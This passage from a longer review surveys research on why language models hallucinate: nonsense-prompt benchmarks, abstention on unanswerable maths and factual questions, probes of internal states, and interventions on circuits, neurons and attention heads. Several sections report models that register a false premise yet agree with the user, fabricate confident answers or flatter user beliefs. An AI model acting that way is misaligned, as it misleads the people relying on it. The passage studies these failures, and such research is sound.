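In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) tested prompts combining real concepts that don't belong together. One prompt asked how to start building a scientific prediction method by "fusing the periodic table of elements with tarot divination". A control prompt asked for a comparison of the two subjects. Replies to the fusion prompt scored significantly higher than replies to the control on a hallucination scale from 0 to 10. DeepSeek's model proposed assigning The Fool to hydrogen and The World to uranium. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the fusion was problematic because science can't test how tarot works, and it scored 2 or 3.

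The study gives only weak support for the idea that fusing unrelated concepts causes hallucination. The evidence comes mainly from one pair of prompts that set different tasks, and inventing a theory calls for more speculation than comparing two subjects. OpenAI's o3 scored all the replies, including its own, and was instructed to look for "hallucination or speculative reasoning", so an imaginative reply could score badly without stating anything false as fact. Each model also gave only three replies to the main prompt. Sato had o3 score each reply five times and treated the resulting 15 scores per model as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

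### What the scores can tell apart

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is a wider collection of nonsense prompts, with 100 questions in its current version. According to Arena, a site that ranks AI models, three models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance. They agree about 80% of the time. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, newer Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time.

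How well a model appears to do depends heavily on how the middle grade, partial pushback, is counted. Gostev's project page, *BullshitBench v2*, reports that the chat version of GPT-5.5 pushed back clearly on 34 questions and partially on 39, leaving 27 that it accepted. It therefore detected a problem in as many as 73 cases. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the scoring mixes a model's ability to detect nonsense with its style of reply. A model that points out the problem and then tries to help with what the user might have meant can score lower than one that bluntly refuses to engage.

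Scores with only two grades provide even less information. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes the instructions for one such grader, which gives 1 if the reply challenges the false presupposition and 0 if it continues as though the presupposition were true. A model with no information about Harriet Tolley would get 0, and so would a model that has the information that she opened a single school but tends to avoid contradicting the user.

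One way to tell these two apart would be to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether Tolley opened a second school. If it says no but gives a date when asked for one, ignorance can't explain the date. The model could still have overlooked the problem, as people do with Moses and the ark, so its answer to the direct question doesn't prove that it noticed the false assumption and went along with it. Written reasoning provides better evidence. If a model writes that it can find only one school and then gives a date for the second, it has stated the relevant fact and not acted on it. But many models don't show their reasoning, and the reasoning they do show may leave out part of what led to the answer.

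None of these grades account for details that a model invents after correcting a false assumption. The reply about one school, May 1853 and forty pupils would score 1 on the two-grade test and probably count as clear pushback on BullshitBench. To catch the invented date and number of pupils, a grader has to check the rest of the reply as well as the correction, as Jung and Gonen did in their hand check of abstentions, described earlier.

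## Does a model that answers anyway know that it should abstain?

A model that invents a date for Harriet Tolley's second school may either lack the relevant fact or fail to use it. "Knowing" can mean having the answer to a question or registering that a question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that these two kinds of knowledge were distinct in five open models. The models' confidence in their answers separated right answers from wrong ones, but it barely separated wrong answers to ordinary questions from answers to unanswerable ones. Identifying the unanswerable questions required a different signal.

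### Maths problems with a missing piece

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models 1,000 unsolvable maths problems. These were ordinary problems that had been altered, for example by deleting a key condition or making it ambiguous. They instructed the models not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem was unsolvable, so any invented answer was a spontaneous hallucination.

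One problem asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)]. The original defined *a* ⊗ *b* as *a*²/*b*, but the altered version specifies only that ⊗ combines two nonzero numbers. One reply assumed that ⊗ meant addition and answered 0.

The replies fell into three kinds.

| Model | Correct abstention | Invented answer | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
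| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

The last column covers replies in which the model used up its 10,000 tokens without reaching an answer, often going back over the problem after writing that something was missing. These replies outnumbered invented answers for every model, so counting every failure to abstain as a hallucination would more than double the hallucination rate.

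Liu and colleagues tested whether the failing models had detected the gap by interrupting their reasoning at various points and asking for an immediate answer. In 19% to 47% of the problems that ended in an invented answer, the model correctly abstained at least once when interrupted. It did so in 53% to 85% of the unfinished replies, though these were longer and so gave it more chances. Averaged over all interruptions, models abstained 6% to 37% of the time when the full reply ended in an invented answer, compared with 70% to 87% when it ended in an abstention.

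The researchers also asked the models, at the same points, to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models explained this correctly for 81% to 98% of the problems that ended in an invented answer. Because the request presupposes that the problem is unanswerable, this result shows only that a model can find the gap once it has been told there is one.

A stricter test uses only what the model writes unprompted. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) includes instructions for an automatic grader that receives the question and the model's reasoning but not its final answer. The reasoning passes only if it explicitly identifies a flaw that rules out a unique answer. Hesitating or redoing a calculation isn't enough. The instructions include the line "Recognition can precede a guess", so reasoning can pass even when the model then invents an answer.

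Models may invent some answers without recognizing that information is missing. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that a model without enough information answers a misread version of the question. On this account, the model that replied 0 correctly solved a different problem, one about addition, and had no doubts to ignore. Both accounts can apply to the same reply, as when s1.1 noted that the question about bolts lacked context and then answered one about the Golden Gate Bridge.

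### Reading answerability from internal states

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from one layer of the network to the next. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict properties of the text from these numbers, such as whether a question is answerable.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, did this with three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each question came with a passage, and a question was unanswerable if its passage didn't contain the answer. The researchers trained each probe on 800 labelled questions. They also tested a hint, an extra instruction telling the model how to reply if a question was unanswerable.

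The table shows how well the smallest model, Flan-T5, and its probe identified unanswerable questions in a set of questions people typed into Google. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a method misses unanswerable questions or wrongly flags answerable ones.

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 5.7 | 85.6 |
| The probe | 86.1 | 86.2 |

Without the hint, the model answered almost every unanswerable question, although a probe could identify most of them from its internal state. The hint greatly changed the replies but hardly changed what the probe could detect. It also reduced exactly correct answers to *answerable* questions by about 7% on average across the three models and three sets of questions.

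Later studies found similar signals in newer models. Liu and colleagues found that probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and that by the end most classified over 80% of problems correctly as solvable or unsolvable. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested 11 models on maths and code questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for cot(−540°), which is undefined. They probed each model before it began its reply. Given one answerable and one impossible question, their probe scored the impossible one higher about 94% of the time.

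Liu and colleagues then used their probe to estimate, after each segment of reasoning, how likely the problem is to be unsolvable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts an instruction to make no unstated assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything is missing, and then ends the reasoning. On 284 unsolvable problems, this raised abstention from 17% to 61% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B. The other three models reached 74% or 75%. On 284 solvable problems, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, and for one model it rose slightly. Abstention rose less, by 7 to 30 points, on a set of easier word problems.

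The researchers also tried replacing the probe with the model's own interim answers, so that an "I don't know" at an interruption triggered the instruction. In the three models they tested this way, abstention reached 42% to 67%, compared with 61% to 75% with the probe. The model's internal state was therefore a better signal of when to give the instruction than its interim answers.

### Is a readable signal knowledge?

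The title of Liu and colleagues' paper says that these models "err knowingly", but a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal state, not that the rest of the network uses it. Slobodkin and colleagues warn that such information can be irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Du and Hu say that "the model knows" is only their shorthand for a readable signal, and that the model may not use this signal when it writes.

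A probe may also detect something that accompanies unanswerability, such as a passage and question having little in common in a reading test. Slobodkin and colleagues made this less likely in two of their three datasets by choosing passages that lacked the answer but were close in meaning to the question. Their probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less well.

Probes for truth have a similar problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. If so, a probe could classify a false answer as true when the answer is built from familiar associations.

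To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the reply changes. The next section describes such experiments.

### Known facts, wrong answers

For ordinary factual questions, the issue is whether the model knows the answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models each question six times. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. They then asked about the known facts again with four different prompts.

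The first prompt asked for entirely factual answers. The second made the request in the voice of an invented character. The third contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test on which half marks were enough and guessing was better than not answering. The fourth put three other questions, with wrong answers, before the real one. The table shows how often the models got the known facts wrong.

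| Prompt | Trivia questions | Questions typed into Google |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for factual answers | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Speaks as a character | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Says that guessing is better | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Shows three wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

Even a request for accuracy could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers.

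The Alice and Bob prompt includes a demand for an answer, yet its error rate was less than 3 points higher than that of the prompt that asked for factual answers. A demand to guess has little effect when the model already has the answer. The wrong examples raised the error rate much more, perhaps because the model continued their pattern of wrong answers.

Some of these errors may come from giving the model fewer examples rather than from the wording of the prompts. The original test of knowledge showed the model three correctly answered questions before each new one, while the first three prompts showed only one.

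The distinction between missing and unused knowledge is still useful in practice. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, the models corrected 9% to 51% of their errors on facts they knew, but only 1% to 3% of their errors on facts they didn't know.

Models can also be confident when they answer wrongly about a fact they know. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, confidence was above the cut-off for 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts. A model that abstained only when its confidence was below the cut-off would still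 make these errors.

The confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would explain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) compared the Alice and Bob prompt with a child's request for help with a school project. Of Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors on trivia questions, pooled across the two prompts, 27% occurred under both, compared with about 4% for errors picked at random.

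### When a familiar association wins

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that a model might fail to use information it has because a familiar association overrides the detail that should decide the answer. For example, when a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there too.

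Their mathematical argument compares the probability of the shortcut answer with that of the right one:

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{f_s}{f_r} \times \frac{c_s}{c_r}$$

Here *f* is how common an association was in the training text, and *c* is how strongly it favours its own answer. The subscripts stand for "shortcut" and "right". If the shortcut is ten times as common and the two are equally strong, the model prefers the wrong answer by about ten to one. But the derivation assumes the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations. This nearly assumes the failure the argument is meant to explain, so the experiments matter more than the derivation.

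The researchers built a test called TrapQA. In its larger part, models chose between two similar scientists based on a description. The description fitted both except for one fact, which ruled one of them out. Separate questions checked whether the model had the relevant fact about each scientist.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, got 24% of the 2,925 questions wrong. In 61% of these errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across four companies' models at two reasoning settings each, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. No model had got both separate questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt supplied profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model-setting combinations produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the facts when they were in the prompt, but often failed to retrieve and apply them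 during the comparison.

These results are good evidence that the models had knowledge they didn't use, but weaker evidence that shortcuts were the cause. The models did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. Hu and colleagues suggest that more specific associations, such as the link between a scientist and an award, caused the errors, but they could not measure how common these associations were in the models' training text.

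The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. The deciding condition is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall an obscure fact. The four models tested still got between 4% and 36% wrong. Every question in TrapQA offers two options, one of which is right, so the test doesn't measure whether models abstain when they should.

### Snowballing

A model can also be misled by familiar words that it wrote itself. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Some asked whether a number was prime, some whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and some whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, but ChatGPT got only 40% of the questions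 right and GPT-4 only 17%.

The models then gave false claims to support their wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote that 10,733 was not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, it answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

Testing whether a large number is prime takes more steps than the model can carry out before its first word, so that word is partly a guess. If the model wrongly answers "No", that answer acts much like a false presupposition in a question. The most likely continuation is a reason why the number isn't prime, and any such reason is false. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly treats snowballing and false premises as one effect, in which the context strengthens an association with a wrong answer.

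All the claims the models had to check in the experiment were false, so a habit of answering "no" would look like recognizing that they were false. This habit might explain the results for prime numbers, where the models' first answer was also "No". It explains the results for senators and flights less well, because there the models had first answered "Yes".

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, in which a mistake in its reasoning led to further mistakes.

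Today's reasoning models are less likely to commit themselves with their first word, but one unsupported claim can still follow another in a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that in the smallest model, a claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest model, it was 2.85 times as likely. This is partly because unsupported claims cluster in answers about unfamiliar topics. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio was lower, rising from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest. A larger model could have a higher ratio and still make fewer unsupported claims overall.

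### Forced and spontaneous errors

Models can fail to use relevant information they have even when the prompt doesn't force an answer. Liu and colleagues allowed "I don't know" in their prompt, and Simhi and colleagues asked only for accuracy in one of theirs. Showing that a model had the relevant information therefore doesn't show that the prompt forced the error.

The distinction affects what a better prompt can achieve. If a model has no date for Harriet Tolley's school, removing the instruction "reply with the date only" can at best turn an invented date into an abstention. If the model has the date but fails to retrieve it under that wording, another wording might produce the right answer.

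Slobodkin and colleagues' hint made models abstain more often but left the internal signal almost unchanged. A demand for an answer may reduce abstention while also leaving the signal almost unchanged. If so, a probe should detect an unanswerable question as easily under "give your best guess" as under a neutral prompt. A false presupposition could instead weaken the signal if the model treats the premise as true. But false presuppositions may not always weaken it, since *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found the same separation between confidence and answerability in real Reddit questions that contained them.

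In one test, Liu and colleagues ended the model's reasoning when the probe flagged a problem as unsolvable, but left out the instruction about abstaining. Cutting the reasoning short mildly pressures the model to answer. Qwen3-8B's unfinished replies fell from 36% to 11%, while its abstentions rose from 47% to 59% and its invented answers from 17% to 30%. Even though the probe had flagged these problems, the pressure added slightly more invented answers than abstentions.

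## What happens inside a model when it answers or abstains?

Several groups, mostly working with small open models, have changed a model's internal state to test whether the model uses the signals that probes detect. Their results explain one kind of spontaneous hallucination fairly well and give some direct evidence on whether forced and spontaneous hallucinations come from the same parts of a model.

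### Layers, heads and neurons

A language model is a stack of layers, often 30 or more, and each layer adds something to the list of numbers that represents a token. Each layer's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for the last word of a question can reflect a name at its start. The rest of the layer, the feed-forward part, handles one token at a time using thousands of neurons, units that add more or less depending on the input. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers for the final token into a score for every token that could come next, and a higher score means a higher probability.

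An intervention changes one of these parts while the model runs. Researchers can silence a part by replacing its output with zero or with its average, or amplify it by multiplying its output. They can also steer the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the list. If the reply changes, the part can affect it. But a large enough change to almost any part will damage the model, so a good experiment includes the same change to randomly chosen parts and a test of whether the model's other abilities survive.

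### A default of "can't answer"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each seem to represent something, such as a particular person or the unfamiliarity of a name. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about, and told it to answer in one word. Although the one-word limit was a mild demand for an answer, the model abstained, apologizing and writing that it could find no definitive record of such a person.

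The model's features suggest that it abstains by default. Any message in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default and let the model reply "Basketball".

When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". The default of abstaining seems to come from post-training. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", much as a pretrained model would.

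The model can also wrongly suppress its default of abstaining without any intervention. The researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It abstained when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model abstained. The request's only premise, that Karpathy had written a paper, was true, so the invented credit was a spontaneous hallucination. The model had information about the person but not about the paper, and familiarity with the name was enough to switch off the default.

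This account rests on a handful of prompts, and some of the experiments did not work as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model abstain about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Other models may have a much weaker default toward abstaining, or none. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, hardly ever abstained on the plain factual questions described earlier.

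### Recognizing a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's lists of numbers into simpler patterns, to look for patterns that appeared only with known names or only with unknown ones.

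The best patterns worked across all four subjects. One responded to known names, such as *12 Angry Men*, and another to unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men". These patterns were clearest in the middle layers, well before the model produces its first word.

To test whether the patterns affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the "unknown" pattern made the model abstain almost every time, and removing its ability to produce that pattern made abstentions much rarer. Steering with the "known" pattern reduced abstentions only slightly, but it could make the model invent details, such as a date of birth (1 August 1994) for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The steering was again forceful, with an added pattern about twice the size of the model's own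 numbers at that point.

The researchers found the patterns in the pretrained model, but steering the chat model with them changed how it abstained. So post-training seems to have connected abstention to a signal that pretraining had already produced. The signal also affects recall. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name took less information from that name.

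Name recognition can reveal some false presuppositions but not others. "Who directed *20 Angry Men*?" falsely assumes that the film exists, and the unfamiliar title is a sign that it doesn't. "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?" contains two familiar names, and only the link between them is wrong. In a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, both names should suppress the default of declining to answer. This may be one reason why false-premise questions had the lowest abstention rate of the six kinds in *AbstentionBench*, though neither study of name recognition tested this explanation. The same mechanism would also make a model more likely to invent a date for a famous founder's second school than for Harriet Tolley's.

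### The margin between answering and abstaining

Many unanswerable questions contain no unfamiliar name. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a wider range of unanswerable questions. They used three sets: questions about matters nobody knows, questions with passages that lack the answer, and problems that need several documents, one of which had been removed.

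Just before a model writes its first word, every possible first token has a score. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and counted every other token as the start of an answer. They then compared the best token of each kind:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score, and Δ is the commit-abstain margin. If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one (*e* to the power 3.25). The sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

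The margin reflects answerability. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were compared, it was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also leaned towards abstaining on about 29% of the answerable ones, so they made errors in both directions.

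Because each head and each feed-forward part adds to the same list of numbers, the margin is approximately a sum:

$$\Delta \approx \kappa + v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_K$$

Each *v* is the contribution of one component, and κ collects a few leftover terms. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of about 80 candidates per model. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates towards fully open in one run and fully closed in another. A component whose gate resisted the push was important to the decision. These components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and feed-forward parts. The researchers describe some as promoting answers and others as promoting abstention.

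The answering components tend to come earlier. On average, about the first two-thirds of the models' layers contained more than two answering components for every abstaining one. The running total of contributions favours answering for roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstains, and then falls sharply. When the model wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and then falls too late to favour abstaining. On this account, a model hallucinates because a late correction is too weak, even though the model has detected that something is missing.

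Amplifying the components shows what they do. The table gives the average error rates across the ten models.

| Change | Unanswerable questions it would answer | Answerable questions it would decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Answering components tripled | 42% | 21% |
| Abstaining components tripled | 20% | 42% |

Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other by about as much. Shifting the confidence threshold would have the same effect, because it would make the model more or less likely to answer but no better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

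Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components by a factor of up to 1,000. Amplifying the answering components almost eliminated false abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining ones left wrong answers at about 26%. They conclude that the abstaining components can correct a model's leaning but cannot guarantee that it abstains. Some of this difference may come from how the margin is defined. All but 17 tokens count as answers, so a model that produces nonsense under extreme amplification would usually count as answering.

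The labels can also be misleading, because the method classifies a component by comparing its contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether it favours answering overall. A component that pushed towards abstaining only on unanswerable questions would therefore count as an *answering* component. This may explain why, contrary to their name, silencing the answering components turned abstentions into answers on 32% of questions and answers into abstentions on only 3%. The group seems to include components that help the model separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the two groups don't simply push the model towards answering and abstaining.

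The evidence that the circuit contains useful information is stronger. A small classifier using only the circuit's contributions correctly classified whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. The same kind of classifier also reached only 69% when using an equal number of components from outside the circuit.

The study covers only questions with no available answer. It doesn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday for a real person, though these make up most of the errors on tests like SimpleQA. It also measures whether the model leans toward answering or abstaining before it writes its first word, and that leaning may matter less in a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

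### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied wrong answers to answerable questions. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without abstaining. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the words containing the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible.

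The neurons whose activity predicted a false answer, called H-Neurons, made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. On new trivia questions, classifiers using them were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. Most also worked on biomedical questions and questions about invented things, although Llama 3.1 8B's classifier scored only 43% on the invented things, below the 51% for its random-neuron classifier.

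The researchers then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 (silent) to 3. Stronger activity generally made the models accept more false premises, such as the assumption in one question that cats have feathers. This would be unexpected if the neurons affected only factual recall. Stronger activity also generally made the models follow false statements in a supplied text, abandon right answers when a user objected and comply with harmful requests. Because the researchers had found the neurons through ordinary factual errors, their effect on a kind of forced error is the most direct evidence so far that spontaneous and forced hallucinations share a mechanism.

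The effects were modest. Compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points for each unit of the multiplier in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Going from silent to triple strength would therefore add about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. These averages cover all four kinds of compliance, so the effect on false premises alone could be larger or smaller. In some models, acceptance of false premises fell at intermediate strengths, perhaps because the intervention had pushed them into states they never normally enter.

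Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as producing "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth. But the same neurons also predicted errors in the pretrained versions of the models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In those versions, the neurons may simply make a plausible continuation more likely than an admission that something is missing, a tendency that would look like compliance in an assistant.

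Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated much of the work with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict false answers, but silencing those neurons had little effect. It lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Doubling the activity of the chosen neurons also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

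If the neurons cause false answers, a fall in accuracy after silencing them is surprising. Two choices make the result hard to interpret. Cavus and colleagues marked abstentions as wrong, so a model that had become more cautious would appear less accurate. They also silenced every neuron their classifier used, which could include neurons that predict true answers, whereas Gao's group changed only those that predict false ones. Cavus and colleagues did not test false premises, so the evidence for the finding that matters most here still comes from the original study. They also did not test the models' general abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the small drop in accuracy.

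The chosen neurons were not unique. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 behaved much like at least one neuron that the method had not selected, and none appeared in all three selections. The neurons seem to be samples from a larger group, which may be why silencing a few of them changes little.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) argue that there is no universal group of hallucination neurons. They trained classifiers in six fields, using five small models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.783 in their own field and 0.563 in the others. But the researchers counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, and the fields included judging the tone of financial news, making moral judgements and finding flaws in computer code. Misjudging the tone of a headline has little in common with inventing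 a fact. Cavus's group trained classifiers that transferred better between trivia, biomedical and general factual questions, scoring between 0.63 and 0.87. Together, the two studies suggest that the signal is partly shared among factual questions and mostly absent from other kinds of error.

### Attention heads that copy the prompt

Experiments on attention heads give more reason to think that forced errors have their own mechanism. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares neutral and misleading prompts about the same images. A model may correctly count three waterlilies when asked how many there are, but describe four when told to "Describe the four waterlilies in the image". Three models with about 7 billion parameters accepted the false number in roughly 20–40% of cases when pictures had two to four objects, and in 80–90% when they had more.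 Models would readily describe fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. They tended to accept the false number more often when they had been less confident of the true count.

The researchers silenced attention heads one at a time to see when silencing one made a model switch from the false number to the true one. They then silenced the three or ten heads for which this worked best, all together. The table shows the results before and after silencing.

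| Model | Repeats the false number | Gives the true number instead | Answers the neutral question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43% → 1% | 46% → 78% | 77% → 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% → 3% | 38% → 71% | 78% → 79% |
| Janus-Pro | 64% → 10% | 31% → 71% | 80% → 79% |

Silencing the same number of random heads from the same layers left the models repeating the false number 38% to 58% of the time. Scores on broader tests of image understanding hardly changed. The chosen heads also mattered when the prompt gave a false colour instead of a false number, so they were not specific to counting.

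The last column matters most for comparing forced and spontaneous errors. The models miscounted about a fifth of the images when asked neutrally, and most of those errors remained after the heads were silenced. The heads copy words from the prompt into the reply, which has little to do with why a model miscounts when asked neutrally. Many of the heads are in the earliest layers. Two of the models share an underlying language model but process images differently, and half of their top ten heads are the same. The copying therefore probably comes from the language model, and text-only models may do something similar. However, a miscount is a mistake of perception, so these results may not apply well to invented facts.

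Other heads have the opposite effect. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each, a small set of heads carried a signal that a statement was false, both when the model judged the statement on its own and when a user pressed the model to agree with it. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B made it agree with false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its factual accuracy stayed at about 70%. The same heads were also active when the model gave false answers when instructed to.

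Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. The silencing experiment shows only that the signal was preventing agreement in many of the cases where Gemma had resisted the user. It can't show that the signal was present in the 28% of cases where Gemma had already agreed, and in some of those Gemma may have lacked the relevant knowledge.

How a model responds to a false premise may therefore depend on the balance between attention heads that copy the user's claim and heads that mark it as false. Silencing the heads that copy the claim makes the model correct the user more often, and silencing the heads that mark it as false makes the model agree more often. Neither change affects the model's performance much when the user isn't pressuring it.

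### One mechanism or several?

In every hallucination, an answer scores higher than an abstention or a correction. This is true by definition, so it doesn't explain what causes hallucinations. Forced and spontaneous hallucinations share a mechanism in a more informative sense only if the same model components make the answer score higher in both.

The H-Neurons suggest that some do. But the copying heads produced a large share of the forced errors in the image study and few of the spontaneous ones. Spontaneous errors also seem to arise in several ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Karpathy came from treating a familiar name as a known answer. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) discusses a different case, in which a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model is right to recognize Obama's name, since it has plenty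 of information about him. The error comes from a strong association with the wrong city, much as in the car-wash question described earlier.

Most plausibly, several mechanisms contribute to a general tendency to answer, which H-Neurons may partly reflect. The evidence that forced errors have separate causes is stronger than the evidence for the shared tendency, because the effects are larger and the random controls are clearer. But the stronger evidence comes from tests where models count objects in pictures, and none of these studies used a current-generation model.

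An answer demand and a false presupposition may also affect different parts of the model. "Reply with the date only" could lower the scores of words such as "Unfortunately" whatever the question, without changing whether the model recognizes the name. A false presupposition could add a claim that copying heads carry forward, or a second familiar name that helps suppress the model's default of abstaining. These effects would correspond to the earlier arithmetic, in which a demand lowers the threshold for answering and a presupposition raises the estimated chance of being right.

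None of these experiments tests that idea, because none tracks the same components on the same factual questions under both neutral and forcing prompts. Gao and colleagues identified their neurons using one set of questions and tested false premises on another. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the pressure to answer. The image study used matched prompts, but it looked for heads that cause forced errors, not spontaneous ones.

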